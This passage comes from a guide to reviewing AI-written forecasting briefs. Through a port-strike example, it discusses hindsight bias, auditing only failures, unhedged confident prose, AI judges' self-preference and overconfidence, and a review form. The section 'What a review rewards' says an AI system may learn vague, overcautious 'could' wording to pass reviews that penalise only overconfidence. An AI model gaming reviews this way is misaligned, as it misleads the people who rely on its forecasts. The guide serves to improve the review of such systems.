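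All these rationales came from people, and half were no longer than 35 words. AI systems write much longer ones, often to a fixed structure, so a pattern such as citing a past frequency may be less informative when the prompt asks for it. *ForeSci* (2026), a benchmark of judgements about future AI research, reports that one type of agent could produce a well-evidenced, easily audited chain of reasoning and still reach the wrong decision, because it made a minor technical issue its main answer.

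### Knowing the outcome

A reviewer who knows that the strike happened will find it hard to see the 85% as a mistake, and one who knows that it didn't may mark down the 46% too. AI reviewers have the same difficulty when they are told the outcome.

*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that starts from a base probability and multiplies the odds for each further factor, much as the reviewer did for the port strike. After each event, an AI judge reconstructed what had happened and graded each factor separately on direction and size. In GPT-5.4's forecasts, it judged 73% of the directions correct and 66% of the sizes well calibrated.

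Marking direction and size separately is good practice, but these percentages partly measure luck. If the dockers' union settled, such a judge might decide that the president's threat had pointed the wrong way, even though it was a good reason to raise the forecast on the day. Another finding is more useful because it concerns information that was often available beforehand. The system included the Iran ceasefire in only about half of the share-price forecasts due on 22 April 2026, even though its own search summaries often mentioned the news.

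The simplest protection is to review the forecast before the outcome is known. If that is impossible, someone else can remove the outcome and all later documents from the file before the reviewer opens it.

### Auditing only the failures

An audit of failures, like FutureSearch's audit of 130 poor forecasts, misses forecasts that were right for the wrong reason. Suppose a system gives 200 possible strikes an 85% chance. In half the cases the evidence supports 85%, and in the other half the system has counted one story three times and the evidence supports only 46%. On average, the results would be:

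| | Strike happened | No strike |
|---|---|---|
| Sound forecasts | 85 | 15 |
| Forecasts with double counting | 46 | 54 |

An auditor who examined only the 69 failures would find double counting in 78% of them, although the system double counted in 50% of all its forecasts. The auditor would also miss the 46 forecasts that contained double counting but still came true. To estimate how common an error is, the auditor should examine a random sample of all the forecasts. Reading the worst forecasts is still a quick way to learn which errors to look for.

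### Confident prose and unread reasoning

Fluent, confident writing makes a weak claim look stronger. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), so a hedge is some reason for caution, but unhedged answers were still wrong too often for a reviewer to trust an answer just because it has no hedge.

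Length can impress a reader in the same way. In the study by Karvetski and colleagues, human ratings correlated at 0.62 with a measure of the rationale's length, but that measure had almost no relation to the forecast's accuracy. According to an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, high-quality visuals can also convey more certainty than the intelligence supports. Reducing the text to a plain list of claims, as in the factual check, removes most of this polish.

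A busy reviewer may also read only the conclusion, decide whether it sounds plausible, and skim the rest. In the port-strike brief, that reviewer would miss the double counting. Even a reviewer who reads the whole brief may look for reasons to accept the 85% after seeing it first. It is better for reviewers to read the source file and write down their own probability before opening the brief.

### AI as the reviewer

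AI reviewers are fast and cheap, and they can be good at simple tasks. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) tested whether models could spot bad forecasts on charts of invented data. The models scored slightly below human experts, with an F1 (a combination of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) above 0.8. But the errors in that test were obvious, while the fault in the port-strike forecast is visible only to someone who traces the sources.

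Models are less reliable when they judge their own work. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked models how confident they were that a proposed answer to a question was correct. The same answer, word for word, appeared sometimes as the model's own response and sometimes as part of the user's message.

The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own than when it appeared to be the user's. Across six open-weight models, the average increase was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. For GPT-5.2, it was 8 to 22 points. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence but didn't remove it. On multiple-choice questions with one right answer, the models' confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. The total averaged 198%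 to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared to come from the user.

These questions had known answers, so the effect may differ for a brief about the future. But the remedy is easy. Instead of asking the system that wrote the brief "Are you sure?", the reviewer can paste the brief into a new session and present it as somebody else's text.

A related bias is self-preference, in which a model acting as judge favours its own output over that of other models. This can look like good judgement, because sometimes the model's own answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates the two by comparing the judge's score for its own answer with a trusted score for the same answer. If a model gives its own brief 9 out of 10 and the trusted score is 7, the bias is 2 points, regardless of how the model scored other models' briefs.

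Hiding who wrote the text only partly reduces the bias. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), changing the word choice and other surface features reduced the harmful form of the bias, but a judge can still recognise its own answer by the opinion it expresses. A judge that shares the writer's mistaken belief will tend to approve the mistake however it is worded. *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) reports a stronger remedy, adjusting the model's internal activations, which reversed up to 97% of the unjustified preferences. Most organisations that buy AI reports can't access these activations, so using another company's model as the judge is more practical, although models from different companies often make the same errors.

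AI judges may also penalise honest uncertainty. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge it tested, including GPT-4o, marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, whether or not the content was correct. Those models are old, and current ones may behave differently. An organisation can test its judge with pairs of correct texts that differ only in a justified hedge. If the judge scores the version without the hedge higher, using it to review the port-strike brief would encourage changing the wording back to "will".

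A model may not correct a problem even after a reviewer points it out. *RAudit* (2026) lists 51 causal-reasoning cases in which five older models all kept their initial errors despite prompts from an auditor. A common error was treating a correlation as evidence of a cause. The list contains only these failures, so it doesn't show how often prompting works.

Detailed questions seem to help. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), which concerns reports on computer security incidents, notes that AI evaluators often give an overall impression when they lack detailed guidelines. Its system turns each checklist item into specific points to confirm in the report. For the port strike, "Is this brief well sourced?" invites an overall impression, whereas a person can check the answer to "Which organisation first reported that the talks had ended, and what were its exact words?" Kumar's AI judges also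 did better with narrow questions, though their agreement with him varied a lot.

### An open question for the US Air Force

The US Air Force has asked researchers how to verify that language models comply with Directive 203. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* lists objectivity, independence from political considerations, and traceability to underlying sources as requirements. Air University's *Trustworthy Integration of Large Language Models* includes the same question in a broader one about building reliable systems.

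A reviewer can check traceability claim by claim when the sources are available. Objectivity and political independence are harder to check, because one report rarely shows whether the system would have treated another government differently. A reviewer can partly test for this by swapping the names of two countries in an invented source file and seeing whether the conclusion changes.

Air University also summarises a 2025 thesis by Andrew Keith, who had ChatGPT and DeepSeek classify the political objectives of historical wars. ChatGPT agreed with a human research team in 60% of cases and DeepSeek in 53%. This is discouraging, but the summary doesn't give the rate at which a second human team would have agreed with the first, and the experiments on Directive 203 suggest this rate might not have been very high.

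*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) reviewed research on AI in open-source intelligence, which uses publicly available information. None of the papers it covered demonstrated a system that fully met all four of its requirements: every claim is traceable, confidence is calibrated, disagreements between sources are visible, and an analyst reviews the result at the end. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Princeton thesis, describes a system that monitors posts on X and analyses geopolitical events in real time. The thesis reports weaknesses in how the system handles adversarial content and produces analysis.

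### What a review rewards

If a review penalises only overconfidence, the easiest way to pass is to write vague forecasts with "could", like those in the wording check. An AI system may learn to write this way if an organisation trains it on such reviews or repeatedly corrects it only for overconfidence.

Excessive caution can do as much harm as overconfidence. Forecasting 50% for a strike that has a 90% chance of happening adds 0.16 to the expected Brier score, slightly more than the error in the brief's 85% forecast adds. A grain trader who receives the 50% forecast may fail to book space at another port even though a strike is very likely.

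Raters in *Better Together* noticed a similar incentive in the official scale. One complained that a report could get "fair" for stating a probability without explanation, but would lose marks for explaining it wrongly. Marcoci and colleagues worry that this encourages conservative analysis. The London study also cites a concern, which researchers had not ruled out, that techniques for reducing overconfidence may produce underconfidence.

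A fair review must let reviewers mark a forecast as too weak and send back a brief that avoids the question. Reviewers also shouldn't treat every mention of doubt as timidity. Karvetski and colleagues found that forecasters who dwelt on uncertainty were slightly more accurate ($r = 0.12$), although the researchers had expected them to be less accurate.

### The review form

The form below keeps the five parts of the judgement separate and has no total score, so a good mark for direction can't make up for a false fact. The possible marks are:

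- **Facts:** supported, contradicted or not found, for each claim
- **Inference:** justified, too strong or too weak
- **Direction:** right or wrong
- **Degree:** too strong, fair or too weak
- **Wording:** too strong, fair or too weak

Here it is for the original port-strike brief, supposing that the review takes place on 5 March.

| Part | Mark | Reason | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | One claim contradicted, one not found, three supported | The talks adjourned and did not collapse. The file doesn't give the strike's length. The three outlets are one source, and the president's statement is incomplete. | Replace "collapsed", query "48-hour", name the single source and restore the members' meeting. |
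| Inference | Too strong | The members have yet to decide on a strike. The port handles 40% of grain exports, not all of them. | Describe the strike as a threat and limit the effect on exports to 40%. |
| Direction | Right | The threat makes an indefinite strike more likely than the base rate of 30%. | None |
| Degree | Too strong | 85% needs a likelihood ratio of about 13, and the news story deserves about 2. | Lower the forecast to about 46%. |
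| Wording | Too strong | "Will therefore call" expresses near certainty, even beside 85%. | Write "roughly even chance", the American term for 46%. |

The rest of the form records what someone would need to repeat the review or score it later.

| Entry | Port-strike brief |
|---|---|
| Question | Will the union call an indefinite strike by 31 March? |
| Reviewer's probability before seeing the system's | None recorded |
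| System's probability | 85% |
| Reviewer's final probability | 46%, with a range of 30% to 63%, entered on 5 March |
| What would change it | The date of the members' meeting, or an end to the talks without a new date |
| System | Source file attached. Model, prompt and research trace requested. |
| AI help with the review | Eight reruns of the original system, which are not independent evidence |
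| Still missing | Date of the brief, issuing office, time of the last news search, length of the warning strike, and how soon earlier indefinite strikes followed warning strikes |
| Person responsible for release | Name to be added before release |
| Outcome and both Brier scores | Left blank until 1 April |

The empty second row is a weakness in this review because the reviewer had seen the 85% from the start, which may have pulled the final estimate upwards. The entry for the system follows a suggestion in The Cipher Brief that analytic standards should cover an AI system's input data, prompts and choice of model. The entry for a responsible person records who owns the analysis, a question the Belfer Center (2024) wants Directive 203 to settle.

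When the stakes are high, three people should fill in the form separately before they compare answers. They can average their probabilities, but they should settle a disagreement about a fact by checking the source rather than by majority vote, because one reviewer may have found a word, such as "adjourned", that the other two missed.

Reviewers must record their probability on the form before the outcome is known, because nobody can reconstruct it honestly afterwards. Once the organisation has enough completed forms, it can compare the reviewers' Brier scores with the system's on the same questions. If the reviewers' scores are no better, they should stop changing the system's forecasts, though they may still be worth employing to correct its factual errors.

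The corrected brief is longer than the original and still has gaps for the issuing office to fill:

> [Date and issuing office to be added.] Dockers have begun a warning strike (length to be confirmed). One news agency reports that the two sides have adjourned their talks, and three outlets reprint its story. The union president says the next stage will be total and that members will meet to decide. There is a roughly even chance (about 46%) that the union will call an indefinite strike by 31 March. Three of ten earlier warning strikes led to an indefinite strike, and the president's threat makes one somewhat more likely this time. The probability could be between 30% and 63%, depending on how much weight the agency's report deserves. Confidence in this estimate is low because it rests on one report and a short record. The probability will fall sharply if the members' meeting turns out to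 be after 31 March, and rise if the talks end without a new date. The port handles 40% of the country's grain exports, and a strike that closed it would interrupt up to that share, depending on how much exporters could send through other ports.
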